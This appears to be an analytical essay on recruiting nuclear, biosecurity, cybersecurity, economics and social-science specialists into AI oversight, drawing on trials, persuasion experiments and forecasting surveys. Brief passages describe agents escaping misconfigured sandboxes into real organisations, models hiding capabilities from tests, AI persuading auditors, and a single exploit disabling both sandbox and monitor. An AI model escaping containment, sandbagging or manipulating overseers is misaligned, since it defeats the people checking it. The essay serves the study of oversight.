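Nuclear engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment because there had been too few reactor accidents to estimate the risk by counting them, and they could not wait for more. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces quantified risk assessment to the nuclear and aerospace industries and highlights the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Analysts using this method start with an event that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe. They list the safety systems that should respond and follow what happens if each works or fails, until every path ends in a safe shutdown or core damage. They then estimate the probability of each failure, multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in damage, and add the results.

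The same procedure works for a developer's safeguards. Suppose a company's agents attempt something seriously harmful 20 times a year. The sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain them, fails in 1 attempt out of 20. The monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, and the employee on duty wrongly dismisses 1 in 10 of its alerts. Harm occurs when the sandbox fails and nobody reacts. The chance that nobody reacts is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.109, so the company should expect 20 × 0.05 × 0.109 = 0.109 harmful events a year, or about one every nine years.

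This calculation would change a judgment about where the company should focus its effort. A perfect monitor would only reduce the rate to one event every ten years, while halving the number of alerts that staff wrongly dismiss would reduce it to one every 17 years. A panel of people who build monitors would probably ask for a better monitor instead.

Defence in depth places several barriers between a fault and a disaster, and it depends on those barriers failing separately. Suppose that in 1 attempt out of 50 the agent obtains administrator access, which both opens the sandbox and disables the monitor. The expected rate rises to about one event every two years, although the earlier figures are unchanged. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, and correlated errors among judges are the same problem. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami higher than the seawall flooded the emergency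 diesel generators that should have kept the reactors cool. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, point out that the operators settled the wall's height and the generators' position before construction began.

A safety case organises this kind of evidence for a regulator, and AI developers and governments have already borrowed the idea. In the nuclear industry, according to Verma and Williams, a safety case classifies the parts of a plant by their importance to safety and analyses the design against the regulations. It rests on the principle of "affirmative safety", under which the developer must show that the risk is below a limit set in advance. An overseer who takes this principle for granted will respond to a lack of evidence that a model is dangerous by asking for more tests, while others may approve the model.

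The main assumption of probabilistic risk assessment, that analysts can list in advance the ways a system can fail, suits a reactor much better than a language model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that language models work in open-ended settings, can make mistakes that look like correct answers, and reach their outputs in ways nobody can readily follow. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) names AI systems' adaptability and inscrutability among the obstacles and proposes a modified version. In this version, the analyst works through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, its "affordances" (roughly, what it can reach and act on) and the areas of life it could affect, rather than a plant's components.

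That gives the analyst something to list, but not the numbers. In the example, the 1 in 50 chance that an agent obtains administrator access determines the result, and nobody could look that figure up. Verma and Williams cite two attempts to write safety cases for AI in industries such as theirs, both for hypothetical systems. They doubt that traditional safety cases can give the certainty that nuclear regulators demand.

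### Biosecurity

Developers worry that a language model could teach someone without training to make a dangerous virus. The usual evidence comes from written biology tests, and the best models outperform experts on several of them. Biosecurity specialists can offer randomised trials, which compare what people achieve in a real laboratory with and without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave all of them four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet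 only. For eight weeks the participants worked by themselves on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its published genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and the inventory of materials included items they did not need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The team's main measure, registered in advance, was success in all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded in all three. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with language models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that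 a model made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A question-and-answer test could not have produced these findings. It has no comparison group, so an overseer cannot learn from a high score how much a model would help someone beyond what a search engine offers. Experts also write the questions in technical language, and they may notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often could not spot the errors. In the DNA task, the models frequently recommended incorrect sequences and materials, and people with access to the models requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people without it. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells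 rather than only describe it.

The trial gives overseers reason to hesitate before treating a high test score as proof of danger, but it doesn't prove safety. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result for the three central tasks is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

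The team had expected much higher figures, 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. In a companion survey, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, predicted 12% and 27%. All three groups overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help. The experts' knowledge of biology did not prevent this error, which many AI researchers would probably have made too and which only the experiment revealed.

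Trials suit AI poorly because models change so quickly. A drug stays the same throughout a medical trial, but OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during this one, and the organisers gave the new models to participants. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn that newer tools may do better and that their figures may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

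### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity specialists assume that an adversary is looking for the weak point and will find it, whereas engineers who estimate how often a component will fail can usually assume that nobody is trying to make it fail. The specialists list what an attacker might want and every way to reach it, then hire people to break in. After the owner fixes the weaknesses these testers found, the testers try again.

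An AI test environment needs the same treatment when the system under test is good at hacking. Suppose a sandbox depends on 30 settings and its designers get each one right 99% of the time. The chance that all 30 are right is only 74%. An ordinary program might run for years without touching a wrong setting, so the designers would have no reason to suspect one. A capable agent may try every route out if its task is easier to finish from outside the sandbox, and a single wrong setting is enough to let it out. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

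A security specialist could change whether a panel believes a report that a model "had no internet access" during a test. A panel would usually accept that statement from the engineers who built the test environment. The specialist would ask who had tried to get out of it, how long they had spent, and whether they were at least as skilled as the model. Until someone had tried, she would treat the statement as a description of what the engineers intended.

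She may well be suspicious of the developer too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. So an auditor with a security background could rightly distrust a company's statements but have no adequate way to check them.

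Security testing fits AI badly in at least one respect. Testers can usually locate a software flaw and, once somebody has repaired it, confirm that the attack no longer works. A model's tendency to misbehave isn't in one place that can be repaired, and training that removes it in the tested situations may leave it intact in others. There is also no natural point at which to stop assuming that a model is adversarial. If an overseer suspects that a model is hiding its abilities, a clean test result could mean either that the model is harmless or that it hides them well, so she needs another kind of evidence before she can approve anything.

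Testing before release also misses attacks that begin afterwards. Williams and Scurrell cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that in 2025 attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools used at more than ninety organisations.

Cybersecurity is probably the closest of the six fields to machine learning. Its specialists write code, and many AI evaluations are hacking tests, which may be why the AI Security Institute names the field in its recruitment notice. These specialists should find it easier than accident investigators would to contest insiders' technical claims, but for the same reason, their errors are likely to overlap more with those of insiders.

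### Economics

Economists are wary of measuring something just because it is easy to count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They asked how much of the extra code that people write with AI ends up in finished products.

Developers who adopt AI tools may already have been more active than others, so a simple comparison between the two groups would mislead. Demirer and colleagues instead matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active over 12 weeks. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. They also checked that the two groups had followed the same trend before adoption, and repeated the analysis with coding tools that did not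 involve AI.

They found that commits, the batches of changes that programmers save, rose by 40% with tools that complete code as programmers type, by 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside the programmer, and by 180% with agents that work alone. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The closer comparison is therefore 140% with 30%, which is still a large drop. Four app marketplaces had more new apps than before, but people did not use new apps more in total.

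Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to stages that people still perform, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that the next stage requires. An elasticity that low means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. Suppose that code C and human review H have equal weight and both start at 1. The standard formula with this elasticity is:

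output = [½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³]^(−1/3)

If the amount of code rises by 180% while review stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%.

An overseer could apply this to a developer's claim about AI that speeds up AI research, which some companies treat as a danger threshold in their own safety frameworks. If the company offers the amount of code its models write as evidence, an economist would ask how many more experiments its researchers completed and whether they led to better models. She might conclude that the company was further from its threshold than the amount of code suggested. But the study could also mislead her. Once agents can review code as well as write it, human effort no longer limits the result, and a panel used to seeing small effects on final output could be slow to notice. The data also come from public projects and app stores, and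 Demirer and colleagues warn that they do not cover software that companies build for their own use, which would include most of an AI laboratory's work.

Measuring final outcomes is also poorly suited to AI oversight because the outcome that most worries overseers is a catastrophe, and they have to judge that risk before there is anything to measure.

### Social science

Machine-learning tests handle the danger of persuasion poorly, because whether a text persuades depends on who reads it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Most of the team, including the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, work at Oxford or the AI Security Institute.

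In the main design, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The experimenters randomly assign each participant to talk with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which, or to have a neutral chat about something else. The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win bonuses.

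Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. These averaged 294 words and came in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how much it persuaded, whether or not the claims were true. People could also barely tell whether their partner had made false claims.

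This could change what an overseer asks a company to do. If a model is too persuasive, insiders might train it to refuse certain topics. The experiment suggests limiting the length and speed of its replies instead, which a company could do without retraining the model. The finding is also relevant to overseers. If a developer's AI system drafts the safety case or answers the panel's questions about it, the panel may receive many claims very quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues list auditors among the people a misaligned system could try to influence.

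In another experiment, professional canvassers from a British fundraising company competed with an AI system to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This supports the claim that AI is more persuasive than professionals, though only with small sums and people who had agreed to chat for pay. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable.

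Such experiments are poorly suited to studying the most serious risks. Someone using AI to steal a model or gain access to a laboratory would need to persuade a particular employee, possibly over months, and no ethics board would approve a realistic test of that. The participants were also all talking to strangers, and the researchers caution that AI may have no advantage over people the audience already knows and trusts.

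Other social scientists study organisations, mostly by interviewing staff, reading internal records and comparing what people do with what the procedures tell them to do. Verma and Williams summarise such work in the nuclear industry, where accidents have repeatedly come from hard-to-predict combinations of technical, human and organisational failures. Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI companies to look at the whole organisation for a similar reason. They call testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the company an "abstraction error". An overseer trained in this way would read a company's written plan for responding to alarms and then ask to interview the people on the rota. She would need months and the company's cooperation, and the company might reorganise the team before she reported.

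### Do the comparisons with nuclear power and aviation mislead?

Critics have long argued that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the comparison to help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and collected the objections. AI is software, which inspectors can't detect or count as they can uranium. It is a general-purpose technology led by private companies, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. It also changes much faster, and no event has produced agreement about its risks as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

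Most of these objections concern treaties, arms races and proposals for an international agency, so they are weaker objections to the narrower suggestion that a nuclear safety engineer might be useful on a panel. Hatz found that the works on domestic safety regulation, which drew on civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as well as nuclear power, were on the whole optimistic about adapting proven frameworks. She argues that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since it can supply concepts, identify failed approaches to avoid, and make ambitious proposals thinkable. She adds that we can also learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. *Beyond Training* is more cautious, and concludes that aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals each offer partial lessons but not a complete template.

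A harder objection is that these industries' methods work because they draw on a great deal of failure data. Verma and Williams attribute the safety of existing reactors to decades of trial and error, shared information, training and outside supervision. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) likewise describes aviation's safety protocols as resting on long-established databases of accidents and near misses, while the AI Incident Database is recent. Without such data, a fault tree for an AI system consists of guesses, and a recruit who is used to trusting fault trees may trust it too much. If Brundage and colleagues are right that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, there is also no time to collect the data.

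The reply is that methods can transfer even where failure data do not, which is more convincing for some methods than for others. Missing data weaken probabilistic risk assessment most, because its final estimate depends on the accuracy of its inputs. Even so, its early steps can show that two barriers share a weakness before anyone knows how often either fails. Aviation's separation of investigators from regulators requires a law and a budget but no failure data. The biosecurity trial, the persuasion experiments and attempts to break out of a sandbox create their own data. Researchers can repeat them on each new model if they have the money, although the biosecurity trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and the persuasion experiments ran over seven months.

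The objection about speed therefore applies more to results than to methods. A recruit from the nuclear industry adds a good deal by asking what could disable the sandbox and the monitor together, but nothing by quoting the failure rate of a pump. The danger is that a specialist may carry over an assumption without noticing it, such as the assumption that the list of possible failures is complete.

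### When a gap has been filled

These fields mostly offer knowledge that AI developers lack. Williams and Scurrell give perhaps the clearest example. They argue that companies' internal "red teams", the people who try to make a model misbehave before release, are mostly adult technical professionals who test for failures they can imagine from their own position. In 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult would have recognised the advice as absurd, so an adult tester might not have thought to look for it. A specialist in child development would add tests for it, and the developers would have little reason to object.

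Once insiders have learnt such a method, they can use it without the outsider. Luca Righetti, a senior researcher on the biology trial, works at METR, and the trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Fault trees and human factors have begun to appear in AI research in the same way. This improves oversight, but it also means a panel may gain most of the benefit of a field within a few years without including anyone from it.

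These fields offer more new methods than different judgments on the same question, but the judgments are harder to copy. The principle of affirmative safety is one such judgment, because two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about who has to prove what. Two overseers with the same facts could also disagree about the biology trial. One may read 5.2% against 6.6% as a sign that a model adds little, while the other points to the pooled estimate of 1.4, the further progress at almost every step and the age of the models, and votes to keep the strictest safeguards. Professional training might explain the difference, if people from nuclear or biosecurity work are used to acting on risks that nobody has yet demonstrated, but so might temperament or politics. We need evidence beyond the methods themselves to tell whether people from these fields do reach different conclusions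 about AI, and whether safety specialists who have moved into another industry kept their own standards there.

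## Do people from other fields judge AI differently from machine-learning specialists?

The Forecasting Research Institute has gathered most of the direct evidence. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts on threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting competition run for the American intelligence agencies.

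The tournament worked somewhat like a mixed panel. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first submitted forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members argued and submitted individual forecasts again. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the hope was that the experts' knowledge, the superforecasters' skill and prizes for accuracy would lead the two sides to agree on good predictions.

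In most categories of risk, debate did not bring the superforecasters and the experts into agreement. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and notes that the debate barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters heard the specialists' case at length and still gave an estimate about one-eighth as high, which is some evidence against the prediction that outsiders will defer. But they had little reason to defer, since the experts were neither their employers nor their permanent colleagues. The experts were not all insiders either, because many worked in think tanks or academic departments that study risk.

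In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to find out why they disagreed (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, was 20% among the "concerned" participants, all of them domain experts, and 0.12% among the sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both sides then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

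The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called the sceptics' answer one of the most thought-provoking results. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. That would still divide an oversight board, because a sceptic who expects trouble in several centuries will approve systems that a colleague who expects it in ten years would stop.

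Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed, so the gap they found does not measure how far apart two professions typically are. Machine-learning specialists also disagree widely among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. A panel could include both men without including anyone from outside the field.

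### Different opinions and different errors

Suppose an insider estimates how long each of four developers would take to shut down a misbehaving system, and we later learn the true times. One colleague always estimates five hours more than the insider. Another has the same average estimate as the insider, but makes mistakes unrelated to the insider's.

| Developer | True time (hours) | Insider | Colleague who always adds five hours | Colleague with unrelated errors |
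|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| B | 20 | 24 | 29 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 22 | 27 | 26 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 45 | 32 |
| Average | 25 | 23 | 28 | 23 |

A survey that reported only averages would show the first colleague differing from the insider by five hours and the second not differing at all. Yet the second colleague's estimates are more useful. The first colleague's errors correlate perfectly with the insider's, because both overestimate B relative to the others and both underestimate C, while the second colleague's errors have zero correlation with the insider's. Averaging the insider's estimates with the first colleague's lowers the typical error from 4.9 hours to 4.5, compared with 3.7 when they are averaged with the second colleague's.

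The first colleague helps a little because she leans the opposite way from the insider. A group that is always more sceptical can correct a bias the insiders share, provided its scepticism is about the right size. If the insiders had no bias, the group would introduce one. The sceptics may also agree closely with one another, so asking three of them may add little to asking one.

The correlation r, which sets the effective number of judges, therefore depends on errors over many cases, and nobody can calculate it until the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's scores on benchmarks (standard tests) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The table shows how much probability each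 group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The domain experts did better on all four, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. On green technology, both groups expected faster progress than occurred, and the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

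The superforecasters seem to have a consistent bias toward expecting less change than the experts do. This made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on green technology. Both groups missed in the same direction in all six examples, but this overstates how often they err together. The Institute chose these examples because they were surprising, and a result surprises a whole tournament only when nearly everyone is wrong about it.

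*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well across all resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on the typical individual by about one standard deviation, so people's errors were far from identical. The Institute's summary does not separate how much of that gain came from mixing the two groups and how much from having more people, which would be the most useful figure for anyone deciding whether to recruit outsiders. Individual forecasters also did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

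The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. A board therefore could not tell who is right about catastrophe by checking who had the better record on benchmarks.

### Economists

The Institute now surveys a larger panel every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. They found "no systematic differences" between the four groups' predictions. The gaps were small and rarely statistically significant.

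Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues analyzed, and the uncertainty each expert expressed accounted for the rest. But an expert's profession was a poor predictor of their views. Replacing a computer scientist with an economist would probably change a panel's average forecast less than replacing one computer scientist with another who held different views. These findings don't show whether the economist's errors would correlate less with those of the remaining members than the computer scientist's would.

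In the panel's later results, the superforecasters' forecasts had caught up with the experts'. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

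The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times rated how important they expect AI to be in 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 in mid-2025 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap roughly halved. An overseer who expected superforecasters to stay as sceptical as they were in 2022 would have been wrong, at least about the pace of progress.

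The same survey allows an early check on accuracy, because it asked the panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it would take a human expert, that any AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, all three groups had probably guessed too low, and averaging their forecasts would have corrected very little because they were so similar.

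*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of economists with AI specialists. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 came from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations, so probably only about half were insiders. Participants spent an average of eight hours forecasting growth and employment, both under their own expectations and under three scenarios for how far AI advances by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

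Economists and AI experts made similar forecasts of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists gave moderate or rapid progress an average probability of 61%, and AI experts gave it 62%. Both groups' median forecast for annual American economic growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5%. Their median forecasts differed when they assumed rapid progress and looked further ahead.

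| If AI progress is rapid | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of national income, 2050 | 45% | 40% |

Even here, individual forecasts overlapped a good deal, and Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small relative to the disagreement within them. They also examined why economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 vary. About 84% of the variation came from each person's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how far AI would advance. This supports recruiting economists for some questions, because the dispute is about how firms and workers respond to AI, and machine-learning training gives no special insight into that.

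The sample limits what these results can show. The team contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and kept 121 after checking that they met the criteria. Nearly all the economists studied either AI or growth and technological change. Economists who study other subjects, such as hospital pricing, may see AI quite differently, and so may those who would never spend eight hours on it. The economists were also forecasting economic outcomes, which they know better than the AI experts do. The results don't show whether economists would match AI experts on questions about a model's behaviour.

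The wording of some questions may also have hidden differences. Respondents in both projects predicted which scenario a panel of experts would judge to be the best match for 2030, and the AGI question had them predict when most panellists would agree that AGI had arrived. An economist and a computer scientist who privately disagree can give the same answer if they expect the same verdict from the panel. The growth forecasts do not have this problem, and the two groups did diverge on those. Separately, comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the Institute revised its report after a reader found an error in how it had presented the scenario question.

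Nobody can yet say which profession's forecasts are better, because the first outcomes will arrive in 2030. The Institute hopes to learn then whether AI experts were more accurate than economists.

### Biosecurity specialists

In 2025 the Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the specialists' median estimate of the annual risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting lab experiments.

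Most of the forecasters did not expect models to do that before 2030, but tests by SecureBio indicated that a model already on the market in the spring of 2025 had done it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the Institute's summary of the study, treats this as a significant misjudgment by both specialists and superforecasters. The specialists had said this event would make them five times as worried, but despite their professional knowledge of viruses, they did not know that it had probably already happened.

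The specialists then made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial of novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete the three central tasks. The median superforecaster predicted 8% without language models and 16% with them, and the median virologist predicted 30% and 40%. The biosecurity experts' medians fell in between. The actual rates were 6.6% without language models and 5.2% with them.

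The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. This may be because they forget how hard the techniques are to learn, but Parry and colleagues caution that one noisy result cannot show that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, though the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of repeated samples drawn from the data.

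All three medians were too high, so combining the groups could not have cancelled the error. Averaging the virologists' 40% with the superforecasters' 16% gives 28%, which is 23 percentage points too high, compared with 35 for the virologists alone and 11 for the superforecasters. Adding superforecasters to a panel of virologists would therefore have reduced its error, but the reverse would have increased it.

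The studies show that biosecurity specialists can be wrong about AI in two directions. Neither included a separate group of machine-learning specialists, so they don't show whether those specialists would have made the same mistakes.

### What a survey cannot show about a panel

Surveys can show whether an economist holds a different view from a computer scientist, but not whether she would voice it in a meeting, vote on it, or keep it after two years in the job. People answer surveys alone, and the results usually appear as group medians, so nobody has to explain an unusual answer to a chair or work the next day with someone they contradicted.

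Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters how the laboratory trial had turned out and showed them one another's predictions. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their estimates then fell into a notably narrower range. Learning the trial result and deferring to one another could each have narrowed the range, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

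Forecasts are also only part of an overseer's judgment. In the study by Karger and colleagues, economists and the public differed only modestly in their forecasts of growth and employment, but 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, against 13.7% of economists. Overseers could differ in the same way. A nuclear engineer and a machine-learning researcher might both give a model a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a survey that asked only for that probability would show them in agreement, but the engineer, used to affirmative safety, might still refuse to approve the model.

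The superforecasters in these studies are a poor substitute for such an engineer. They earned their reputation by predicting events, most of them political, and did not need to have run a plant, investigated an accident or turned down a safety case. They may generally tend to expect little change, which would explain their forecasts for both AI and green technology. A safety professional could well be more inclined to expect that something will go wrong.

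The studies provide direct data on only two of the six fields that might supply recruits, economics and biosecurity, and of these only economists are compared with AI specialists. None of the studies reports separate results for aviation safety specialists, nuclear safety engineers or cybersecurity specialists. The tournament included experts on nuclear policy, but their profession is different from running a reactor safely. The studies also do not separate sociologists, psychologists or other social scientists from policy researchers and other academics. An institute could fill the gap by giving accident investigators and machine-learning researchers the same few dozen past incidents, with the outcomes concealed, and comparing their mistakes case by case.

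## Did lay members of Australia's central bank board defer to its specialists?

Members of a central bank's board, unlike survey respondents, have to defend their views to specialists in person. For years, most of the outside members of Australia's board had built their careers in fields other than economics.

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) tries to keep inflation between 2% and 3% while maintaining full employment. Its main tool is the cash rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Raising it slows inflation but increases unemployment, so the board has to judge how fast prices will rise over the next year or two and how much unemployment to risk. Until 2025, the nine-member Reserve Bank Board set the rate. The governor, the deputy governor and the Secretary to the Treasury (the finance ministry's top official) were automatically members, and the Treasurer,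 Australia's finance minister, appointed the other six. Those six could outvote the three specialists if they agreed.

Most of the outside members under Philip Lowe, governor until September 2023, were company directors, according to a table from Crikey. Wendy Craik also chaired the steering committee of a national programme to eradicate fire ants (Reserve Bank of Australia, 2022). The clearest exception was Ian Harper, the dean of Melbourne Business School, who has a doctorate in economics.

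The bank's economists gave lay members forecasts and usually a recommendation, much as a developer's engineers would give an oversight board a safety case. But the bank can reverse a bad decision within weeks, and its staff have no product to sell. Both differences give a lay member less reason to resist the specialists than an AI overseer would have.

### What the reviewers found in 2023

A three-person panel spoke to current and former governors, board members and staff for its 2023 *Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia*. The panel called the board's outside members outstanding leaders in their fields but was much less happy with how the board acted. The board had not voted against a recommendation of the bank's executive in at least a decade.

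Some board members told the reviewers that their role was to provide real-time feedback on the economy or an informed second opinion. Others called it a "pub test", a check on whether a decision would make sense to ordinary people. The reviewers concluded that outside members offered a non-expert challenge, and that nobody from outside was adequately testing the economic judgments behind the decisions.

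The reviewers blamed this partly on the outside members knowing less economics than their counterparts at the Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve, Norway's central bank and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. During the pandemic, when the executive proposed complicated new ways of holding down borrowing costs, members who understood the financial system better might have suggested other designs. Some people inside and outside the bank also told the reviewers that a less expert board had reduced the demand for technical research among the staff. The arithmetic of averaging leaves out this drawback because it treats the specialists' accuracy as fixed, but specialists may put less work into a technical argument that their audience cannot follow.

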